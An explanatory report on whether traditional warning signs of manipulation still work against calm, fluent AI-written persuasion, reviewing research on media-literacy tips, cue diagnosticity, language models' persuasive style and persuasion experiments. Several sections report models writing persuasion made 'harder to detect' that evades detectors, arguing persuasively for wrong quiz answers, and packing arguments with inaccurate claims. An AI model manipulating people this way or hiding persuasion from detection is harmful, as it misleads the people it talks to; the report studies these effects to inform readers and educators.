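# Do the usual warning signs of manipulation still work against calm, fluent text written by AI?

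## The warning signs people look for, and what makes a sign useful

Media literacy is the skill of finding, judging and making media messages. Since 2017, librarians, governments and technology companies have tried to teach the public the judging part, often with a short list of warning signs such as angry headlines, spelling mistakes and claims too wild to be true. They designed the early lists for false news written by people. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can write persuasive prose that is calm, correctly spelled and moderate, so anyone who relies on the old signs or teaches them needs to know whether they still work.

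Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Much of it is harmless or beneficial, as when a doctor lays out the trial results for a vaccine. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or hiding its purpose, so that they cannot fairly weigh the reasons given. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting mental shortcuts.

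Neither definition mentions anger, spelling or extremity. A text is manipulative because of how it influences people and what its author is hiding. Readers can't see either of these, so they rely on cues, which are features of a text that people take as signs of something else. A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement based on one or a few cues, such as "the headline is in all capitals, so I don't trust it."

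### The signs that guides teach

Facebook worked with the nonprofit First Draft on what is probably the best-known list of warning signs, ten tips for spotting false news. In April 2017 it began showing the tips above the posts in users' feeds in 14 countries, and it also printed them in full-page newspaper advertisements. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, call the tips almost surely the most widely distributed lesson of their kind. The first tip, as worded in Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018), covers tone: "False news stories often have catchy headlines in all caps with exclamation points." It also covers extreme claims: "If shocking claims in the headline sound unbelievable, they probably are." Another tip covers carelessness: "Many false news sites have misspellings or awkward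 layouts." Seven others deal with lookalike web addresses, unfamiliar organisations, doctored photos, impossible dates, unnamed experts, stories that no other outlet carries, and jokes. The tenth is a general reminder that some stories are false on purpose.

IFLA, the international federation of library associations, had published its own version a month earlier. Its poster, *How To Spot Fake News* (2017), lists eight steps, and the College of Coastal Georgia's *Evaluating Information* still reproduces the wording for students. The poster warns that headlines "can be outrageous in an effort to get clicks", but most of its steps involve looking something up (the site's mission, the author, the links, the date) rather than judging the wording.

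Later guides kept the surface signs. The Government of Canada's *How to identify misinformation, disinformation and malinformation* (2024) tells readers to ask whether the content provokes an emotional response, makes a bold statement on a controversial issue, makes an extraordinary claim or contains clickbait. It also lists unprofessional logos, colours and spacing. It adds that a single "yes" does not discredit a text and is only a reason to look further. The same government's handbook for its own staff, *Countering Disinformation*, repeats the emotional, bold and extraordinary signs, and adds content that "seems too good to be true".

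Mozilla's *Misinformation in the age of AI* still includes familiar warning signs, although it opens by saying that most of the time readers cannot tell what is real. It tells them to look for poor or wooden grammar, outrageous content, anger and swearing, and usernames made of random characters. It also adds a newer sign, words such as "delve" and "tapestry" that chatbots are known for overusing. Near the end, it says that "terrible grammar is sometimes very human", which weakens its advice on grammar.

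### The signs people use

Readers may well not do what guides teach. The closest look at their actual habits is *Shortcuts to trust* (Ross Arguedas, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people judge news from sources they have never heard of. The researchers spoke with 232 people in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seventy took part in group discussions and 62 in long interviews. The other 100, chosen because they trusted few news outlets and cared little for politics, opened Facebook, Google or WhatsApp on their own screens and talked through what they saw.

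Many interviewees judged headlines by tone. They rejected those they found sensational or inflammatory because they thought writing that tries too hard to grab attention probably has a motive behind it. Ruben, a British participant, looked out for words meant to scare or anger him and said, "The more you have of those, the less trustworthy it is." Others went by layout, or by pop-ups and intrusive advertising. A smaller group in every country mentioned spelling and grammar. Renata, in Brazil, reasoned that somebody normally revises a headline before it goes out, so a mistake suggests that nobody did. A language model can produce clean spelling without an editor, so the absence of mistakes no longer suggests that somebody checked the text.

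So far this matches the guides. But participants also used cues that made them trust a text, and no guide quoted above recommends taking these at face value. They took photographs and video as proof, and trusted stories that friends had shared, posts with many likes, accounts with a blue tick and whatever Google ranked first. They also liked numbers. Ruben, who distrusted emotive words, said of one search result, "That's got lots of figures, so that seems reliable." A calm article full of statistics would pass both of his tests, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

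Interviews of this kind depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to say, as Ross Arguedas and colleagues acknowledge. Surveys have the same weakness and usually produce a more flattering picture. In a Pew Research Center poll of American adults, summarised in AllSides' *What makes a news story trustworthy?*, 88% said the outlet matters in deciding whether to trust a story, 86% said the same of the sources it cites and 77% of their gut instinct. But the low-trust users in the Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* rarely clicked through to the original source. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, 13% could not name anywhere they would go to check something.

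Experiments show that credibility cues have a modest effect on people's judgements. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pools such experiments and finds that adding a cue to a post raises how believable people find it by about 0.3 standard deviations. Signs of an expert or authoritative source had a larger effect than likes, comments and shares. This result concerns only belief, so a cue could have this effect even if it were always wrong.

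### Discernment and general suspicion

To find out whether advice helps, researchers need to distinguish discernment from general suspicion, which looks similar. Discernment is how much more a person believes true items than false ones, and general suspicion is lower belief in both.

Suppose a reader believes 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones. After a lesson on warning signs, the reader believes 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones. Belief in false stories has halved, so a test that used only false stories would make the lesson look successful. But the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, which means the reader has become more skeptical of all stories without getting better at telling true ones from false ones.

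*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, to separate two reasons people may accept false news. They may be unable to tell true from false, or they may need little convincing to accept any claim. People with the first problem also reject many true claims, while those with the second reject few. Making people warier helps only with the second problem, and it makes them doubt true claims too. In earlier experiments described in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, people whom researchers had made suspicious of the senders got better at catching false messages but worse at recognising true ones.

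Readers are less gullible than most guides assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news well above false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. Their errors were somewhat bigger on true stories, which they tended to doubt, than on false ones (a difference of 0.32). Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. Trust is also low outside the laboratory. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that only 37% of people across 48 countries say they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the survey began in 2015. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (Goodsett, 2026), an article for academic librarians, collects evidence that cynicism about news drives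 people towards less reliable platforms and leaves them more open to misinformation. Advice that only makes readers more suspicious may therefore do harm.

Nearly all these studies sort items into true and false, but the worry about fluent AI text is manipulation, and a writer can manipulate using only true facts. How well people tell true news from false is the best measure with plenty of data behind it, but it is only a stand-in for the skill of noticing manipulation.

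### What Facebook's tips achieved

Guess and colleagues ran the main test of the classic advice. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,907 people in the United States just after the November 2018 midterm elections. Some participants, chosen at random, first read the exact text of Facebook's ten tips. Everyone then rated the accuracy of eight real headlines, shown with a photo and web domain as in a Facebook feed, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Some headlines came from mainstream outlets, some were false, and others were "hyperpartisan", which the researchers define as technically factual but slanted in a deceptive way.

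The tips lowered the rated accuracy of false headlines by 0.196 points, about four times the 0.046-point drop for mainstream headlines. Discernment rose by 26.5% compared with the group that saw no tips, and the share of people who called a false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Ratings of slanted but factual headlines fell by 0.176 points, nearly as much as for false ones. Those headlines are the closest the study comes to manipulation as opposed to plain falsehood, and the old advice seems to have worked on them too.

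This is a respectable result for ten short tips. None of the other randomised media literacy trials that Guess and colleagues compared had a larger effect on false headlines. But about three weeks later, the tips' effect on false headlines had shrunk by more than half, though a small gain in discernment remained. Web-tracking data for some participants showed no change in their visits to false news sites.

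The results in India were more mixed. Among 3,273 people in an online sample, three-quarters of them graduates, a six-tip version improved discernment by about 17%, but the improvement was no longer measurable in a second survey a few weeks later. Interviewers also visited 3,744 people in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, where only 11% used WhatsApp, and read the headlines aloud. The tips had no detectable effect on this group.

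In the American sample, the tips reduced belief most for headlines that people in the comparison group already found implausible, so readers were somewhat selective in their new wariness. The online Indian sample showed no such pattern, and Guess and colleagues suspect that those readers became more sceptical of headlines in general.

Later tests of similar advice disagree with one another:

- Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026), in *Brief and Effective*, found that tips improved discernment among Slovak adults judging false news on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine.
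- Facebook-style tips had a worse result on health news. As its title indicates, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found more doubt about accurate and inaccurate cancer stories alike.
- *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, an experiment with 1,336 people, pitted two kinds of lesson against each other. Teaching people to inspect the content itself, for example for unusual formatting, increased doubt about true and false news together. Teaching them to consult outside sources raised belief in true news and lowered belief in false.
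- Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024), in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment*, turned the usual advice round and gave some of their 3,919 American participants tips on what to trust. Discernment improved, and so it did with the ordinary sceptical tips.

In *Unbundling Digital Media Literacy Tips*, Guess, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave each participant one or more of ten tips, or none, to test which ones worked. Nearly every tip made people choosier about what they would share. Only the tips that pointed to a post's source made them better at telling true from false; tips that encouraged general scepticism did not. The researchers' explanation is that, in the posts they had picked, the source happened to be a very good guide to accuracy. With a different set of posts, a different tip might have worked best.

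### When a cue helps

In general, a cue helps a reader spot manipulation only if it is more common in manipulative text than in honest text. How sinister the cue feels doesn't matter, and how often manipulators use it is not enough on its own. Even if every manipulative article contained the word "the", the word would be useless as a warning, because honest articles use it just as often.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one text in ten is manipulative, and that emotive wording appears in 60% of manipulative texts and 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 texts, 60 of the 100 manipulative ones and 180 of the 900 honest ones would be emotive. Seeing emotive wording therefore raises the chance that a text is manipulative from 10% to 25%, because 60 of the 240 emotive texts are manipulative. Seeing calm wording lowers it to about 5%, because only 40 of the 760 calm texts are manipulative.

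Now suppose the manipulators switch to calm text, so that only 15% of what they write is emotive, while honest writers change nothing.

| | Manipulators write emotively | Manipulators write calmly |
|---|---|---|
| Emotive texts among 100 manipulative ones | 60 | 15 |
| Emotive texts among 900 honest ones | 180 | 180 |
| Chance of manipulation if the text is emotive | 60 in 240, or 25% | 15 in 195, or about 8% |
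| Chance of manipulation if the text is calm | 40 in 760, or about 5% | 85 in 805, or about 11% |

If a reader starts by assuming a 10% chance of manipulation, emotive wording now lowers that estimate slightly. Calm wording used to halve the estimate but now barely changes it.

A cue's usefulness depends on how often it appears in manipulative text divided by how often it appears in honest text. At the start this ratio is 60 to 20, or 3, so seeing the cue triples the odds of manipulation from 1:9 to 3:9. After the switch the ratio is 15 to 20, or 0.75, so seeing the cue lowers the odds. A cue with a ratio of exactly 1 gives no information about whether a text is manipulative.

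After the switch, a reader who still distrusts emotive text does worse than one who ignores tone. Before it, believing only calm texts meant accepting 80% of honest texts and 40% of manipulative ones, a gap of 40 points. Afterwards it means accepting 80% of honest texts and 85% of manipulative ones, so discernment falls to −5 points, and the reader still rejects 180 honest texts in every 1,000 texts. Distrusting calm text instead wouldn't help, because 720 of the 805 calm texts are honest.

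Fluency, the ease with which a text reads, can fail in the same way. People tend to treat easy reading as a sign of truth, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains why this habit can be sensible as long as fluency and quality go together. Professional-sounding prose used to take expertise or effort, so readers could infer something about the writer from it. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which one kind of sender can produce the signal and the other cannot. Language models make the signal easy for everyone to produce, and readers who go on trusting it fall into what the paper calls a "Fluency Trap".

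The old signs may still be useful. Pfänder and Altay point out that false news has tended to be more sensational, surprising and disgusting than true news because those qualities attract attention. A site that depends on clicks still has a reason to publish sensational articles, whatever software writes them. Manipulators have most to gain from a calm tone when they want to change readers' minds and don't need them to share anything. Readers will probably meet both kinds. If half the manipulative texts in the example stayed emotive at the old rate and half became calm, emotive wording would still be a warning, raising the chance of manipulation to about 17%, but calm wording would give little reassurance, lowering it only to 8%.

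## How machine-written persuasion is worded

In the invented figures above, the manipulators' switch to calm text was only an assumption. To test whether language models write calmer persuasion than people do, researchers give both the same task and compare the texts. Many use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that checks a text against lists of words and calculates, for example, what share of its words are emotional. These counts are easy to repeat but don't reflect context, so "I'm not angry" scores as angry.

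When models are simply asked to persuade, they mostly write in a calm, reasoned way. But they don't always use fewer emotional words than people do, and one extra line of instruction can change their style a great deal.

### The default style

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared messages from two of OpenAI's 2022 large language models (LLMs), GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with messages from ordinary Americans. The models and the people argued for a public smoking ban or, in a second study, a ban on assault weapons. In the first study, the researchers asked for about 200 words that could persuade a reader and did not mention tone. The human writers competed for a $100 bonus.

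The messages raised support for the policies by roughly 2 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, whether a person or a model had written them. But readers thought the models' messages came from people who were better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. The differences in anger and storytelling were two to three times as large as those in knowledge and logic. Ratings of warmth, morality and assertiveness did not differ significantly. Stereotypes about machines do not explain these impressions, because 94.4% of those who read a model's message in the second study thought a human had written it.

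Measurements of the texts showed similar differences. The models' messages averaged 237 words, compared with 200 for people's, and their reading level was about one school grade higher. The models scored 82.8 on LIWC's measure of analytic wording, which rises with formal and logical language, and people scored 58.9. The models almost never wrote "I". The overall score for emotional tone did not differ significantly, but it sets positive words against negative ones, so readers can notice a difference in anger that it doesn't show.

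GPT-3 is old by the standards of this field, but when Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same request a year later, they got messages with very similar wording.

Newer models favour logical argument even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using questions from Reddit. They compared the models' answers with the most popular human replies to the same posts. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns and 22.6% of the human replies. The models also cited evidence more often. People used more negative emotion and personal testimony, and sometimes time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' answers.

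In conversations about mental health, more than half of the models' turns contained encouragement, compared with about a fifth overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, did the labelling, after the researchers had checked it against their own judgements on a small sample. "Logical appeal" is also a broad label. Still, a threefold gap is hard to explain by labelling errors alone.

### Calm is not the same as cautious

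A calm writer can still sound very sure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), a persuader chatted with each person taking an online quiz and argued for either a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who was paid for succeeding or an AI model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek v3).

Claude wrote an average of 69.9 words per chat, DeepSeek 51.1 and the human persuaders 14.2. Claude's sentences were twice as long as the human ones, and it used about seven times as many difficult words. Some of this difference must come from typing speed, since the people were chatting live. In the study by Bai and colleagues, where writers could take their time, the models' messages were only about a fifth longer than the human ones. Length matters mainly because a longer message can hold more facts. *AI out-persuades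 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to supplying more information, faster.

Liu and colleagues also counted words that express certainty or doubt. Claude used fewer hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", than people did, and fewer ordinary intensifiers, such as "deeply". It used more absolute intensifiers, such as "completely" and "totally", which the researchers cautiously link to its success. The emotional slant of its messages did not differ significantly from that of the human ones. A reader who takes an even tone as a sign of an open mind would have misjudged these messages.

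### More analytic and more emotional at once

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that analytic and unemotional language do not always go together. They asked three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) to revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They then compared the results with the students' own revisions.

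The models made the essays more analytic. They cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many more adjectives. Yet they increased the share of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. When students revised their own essays, these shares typically changed by less than 5%.

An example from the study shows how a text can sound calmer and still score higher for emotion. One student mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5-mini turned this into "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber" and, later in the paragraph, praised the technology's "potential to save lives". The new version reads like a briefing paper, but words such as "fatal" and "save" can raise an emotion count even when the tone is calm. The score may also rise because the model removes pronouns and other small words, which makes every remaining kind of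 word, including the emotional ones, a larger share of the text. Either way, the finding is compatible with calm-sounding prose, which may still contain many words chosen for their emotional pull.

The same research included a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among people who let the model do much of the writing than among people without access. These heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion. They chose how much to use the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Nobody had told them to persuade the reader, so their neutrality is weak evidence of what a model writes for someone promoting a side.

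Models can also be openly emotional. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had GPT-4.5 and human writers compose short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and told both to "feel free to use emotionally engaging language". The model used more emotional and more moral language than the people did, though the two hardly differed in negative tone. With a limit of 280 characters, writers trained in the behavioural sciences produced longer posts than the model.

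In an older experiment, *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three requests on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The first asked for emotional arguments, the second for rational arguments, and the third simply for arguments to change someone's mind. Emotional wording was most common with the first request and least common with the third.

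But the plain request also produced the most negative tone in eight of the twelve models, and in most of them the most anger. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that models are calm by default. However, the emotional and rational requests also described the reader's gender and personality, while the plain one did not, which could explain the difference in anger. The experiment also had no human writers, so it can't show whether the models were angrier than people would have been on the same subjects. Bai and colleagues did compare models with people, and the models came across as less angry.

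### Four instructions, four styles

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest test of how much the instruction matters. The researchers built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts that models wrote in six languages, starting from human writing that earlier researchers had labelled as persuasive. The English source texts came from news articles, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's opinions. The German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian source texts came only from news articles.

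Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then wrote a new version of each text under each of four instructions:

- **Paraphrase.** Reword the passage, keeping its meaning and its level of persuasion the same.
- **Subtle rewrite.** Keep the meaning but make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect".
- **Intensified rewrite.** Keep the meaning but make the persuasion stronger.
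- **Open-ended writing.** Write a short persuasive text from a one-sentence neutral summary of the original, without seeing the original itself.

Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English results. They agreed that 88.2% were faithful to the source, persuasive and in line with the instruction. Most of the failures were small factual slips, and 97.7% of the results met the criteria that concerned only persuasion. So the models rarely made a text "subtle" by removing the persuasion.

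The same four models then served as detectors. Each read the persuasive texts along with non-persuasive human ones and answered yes or no to whether a passage contained persuasion. The instructions told them to say no unless they were sure. Modzelewski and colleagues scored the answers with a standard measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = (2 × hits) ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

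A detector's F1 score falls when it misses persuasive texts or flags non-persuasive ones. On average, F1 was 9.75% higher for open-ended machine writing than for human-written persuasion in English, and 20.42% lower for subtle machine rewrites. These are relative changes, so a 20% drop would take a score of 0.75 to 0.60.

The published F1 scores can be converted into the number of texts that each detector flagged, which is easier to picture. Every test used the same 500 non-persuasive texts, so a detector's false alarms stayed constant and only its hits varied. On English news articles, for instance, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.740 on human-written persuasion, which corresponds to 361 hits, 139 misses and 115 false alarms. The last two columns of the table give the number flagged for two of the detectors.

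| Text | Average change in F1 (all English texts) | Flagged by GPT-4.1 Mini (news) | Flagged by Gemini 2.0 Flash (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuasion | baseline | 72% | 89% |
| Paraphrase | −0.67% | 66% | 89% |
| Subtle rewrite | −20.42% | 31% | 71% |
| Intensified rewrite | +5.33% | 85% | 97% |
| Open-ended writing | +9.75% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Non-persuasive human text | does not apply | 23% | 46% |

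GPT-4.1 Mini detected nearly all of the open-ended texts, which the models wrote freely, but fewer than a third of the subtle rewrites. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected more of the rewrites but also flagged nearly half of the texts that contained no persuasion. F1 for subtle rewrites fell by 20% on average, with drops ranging from 5% to 46% depending on the detector and the kind of text. In the other five languages, subtle rewrites were also the hardest to detect and open-ended texts the easiest.

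Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 features of wording and grammar in the English texts. Under every instruction, the models tended to use a more varied vocabulary than people, with less repetition and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Other features depended on the instruction. Intensified rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best", and open-ended texts contained more commands. Subtle rewrites used "might" more often and made plain statements where people would have used exclamations or rhetorical questions. Claude hedged less than people in the quiz, but the models in this study hedged more when asked to hide the persuasion, so cautious wording can also be a way to persuade.

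The calm tone is therefore often chosen by whoever instructs the model. Given the same passage, the same model can produce a text that a detector almost always catches or one that it usually misses, and it takes no skill to ask for the second kind.

The result for open-ended writing may not mean that models left to themselves write loud, obvious persuasion, because the instruction in Persuaficial listed six approaches to persuasion, including attacks on reputation and "manipulative wording". The request in Bai and colleagues' smoking ban study had no such list, and readers found those messages calm. The instructions may explain the difference between the two studies.

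The study's detectors were language models, so the scores do not show how many subtle texts a person would notice, or whether those texts would still change anyone's mind. They were also set up to detect persuasion in general, not manipulation. One of the six approaches, "justification", covers giving a reason for a claim, which honest writers routinely do.

### The library passage

An invented example, the library passage, will make the later checks easier to try out. Its town and figures are fictional.

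> **Invented text**
>
> Public libraries have served this town well, and any decision about them deserves care. But the way residents use them has changed. Recorded visits fell by 31%, from 200,000 in 2019 to 138,000 in 2025. The buildings still need heating, repairs and staff, and money spent on them is not available for other services that residents value. Closing some branches would allow the council to put its resources where they might do the most good, without abandoning reading or learning. On the evidence of the past six years, it is the responsible choice.

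The arithmetic is correct, since 138,000 is 31% less than 200,000. The passage has many of the features researchers measured in machine-written persuasion. It gives figures and reasons, never says "I", tells no stories and makes only plain statements. It includes one "might". Its few warm words, such as "care", "good" and "responsible", all favour the writer or the proposal. A reader can't tell from the wording whether a council officer or a language model wrote it.

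## How far machine-written persuasion moves people, and why

The library passage gives figures and reasons in an even tone, which experiments suggest is an effective way to change minds, at least among people who have agreed to pay attention. In the largest paid online study, arguing with a language model for a few minutes shifted people's opinions by around 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts. The effect is far smaller when a chatbot has to work its arguments into everyday conversations.

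### Why facts worked best

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect by comparing final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

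In each chat the model followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one said only "Be as persuasive as you can". Six others each prescribed a method from research on political persuasion:

- supply plenty of facts and evidence
- ask about the person's views and listen before arguing, which canvassers call deep canvassing
- tell personal stories
- show that other people, especially similar ones, already agree
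- connect the position to the person's own moral values, known as moral reframing
- copy the rhetoric of debates in the British Parliament

The last instruction described all six methods and let the model choose.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a basic instruction that named no method. The second-best method gained only 1.4 points over the basic instruction, and deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this ranking applies to the methods as current AI carries them out, so it doesn't show that listening or storytelling fails when people do it.

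To find out why facts did so well, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every checkable factual claim in about 91,000 conversations. The number of these claims in a message or conversation is its information density. GPT-4o's counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 when given the other instructions.

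Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). How closely persuasion follows information density is much less certain. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the averages for the different instructions fell exactly on a rising line, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be very loose or nearly perfect.

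The researchers also randomised the instructions, not the number of facts. A model told to use evidence may also change its tone or structure, and these changes could account for some of the persuasive effect.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about AI, added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6. Changes developers make after that training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Those conversations averaged 22.5 claims, four times the usual number.

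### More facts, less accuracy

A fact-checking model with access to web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when models made more factual claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

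Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. In one test, a model told to make information up was no more persuasive than it had been with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. This test is fairly weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But it fits their finding that, once they accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones didn't go with more persuasion. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

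People are poor at noticing such errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Ruben, the British interviewee, thought a search result was reliable because it had "lots of figures", the same feature that seems to make AI persuasive.

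Accuracy scores also miss selective evidence, facts that may each be true but are chosen so that together they mislead. The library passage makes three checkable claims: two visitor totals and the percentage fall between them. All three could pass a fact-check even if every other figure on the town's libraries supported the opposite conclusion.

### A single message and a conversation

People often encounter persuasive text in an article or a post rather than in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations moved opinions further, by about 3 more points for GPT-4o and 3.6 more for GPT-4.5, which is roughly 50% more than the messages did.

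So a calm page of text can shift opinion without any conversation. The effect was larger than the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found for messages of similar length from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although the countries and issues differed. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained. The researchers report no such follow-up for the messages, so it is less clear how long the effect of reading lasts.

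### Models against people

The UK study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether models persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. It found no real difference. On average, models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

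The results behind that average varied much more than chance would explain. The seven studies include Bai and colleagues' experiments, in which models and people did about equally well, and Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, in which the model did better. Seven of the 12 results came from comparisons of single messages, and five of the 12 came from tests of models in the GPT-3 family. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

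*AI out-persuades expert humans*, from June 2026, set models against the strongest human persuaders yet. Several of its researchers had worked on the UK study. Members of the British public had a text chat about one of ten policies with either a model or a human persuader, and weren't told which. The models always used the facts-and-evidence strategy. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further the models moved it.

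| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the policies, each did about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own earlier chats. Even so, no individual persuader in any group did reliably better than the AI.

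The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' reply length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This is better evidence that facts matter than the correlation in the UK study, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. But the slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people more time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

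In another experiment, an AI was also more effective than human canvassers at raising donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the charity chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

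### When the persuader argues for a wrong answer

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to judge whether a change of opinion is for the better. Liu and colleagues could judge this in the quiz experiment because each question had one right and one wrong option. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They knew that their chat partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

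When the persuader argued for the wrong answer to a quiz question, people chose it 46% of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% if it was a paid human. Those figures overstate the persuaders' effect, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with that group, deception by Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and deception by humans lowered it by about 8.

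When the persuader argued for the right answer, people followed Claude 89% of the time and humans 85%. They followed persuaders less often toward wrong answers, so they were far from helpless, although some of that difference must come from what they already knew.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point with each further question, mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. The human persuaders didn't become less persuasive. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount Claude after noticing it was wrong. After someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Learning this way depends on dealing with the same source repeatedly and knowing enough to spot some of its errors, neither of which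 is possible for someone reading a single unsigned article.

To explain Claude's success, Liu and colleagues looked at five features of its messages, including length and emotional slant. When they tested all five together, only words of complete certainty, such as "totally", accounted for a measurable part of Claude's lead.

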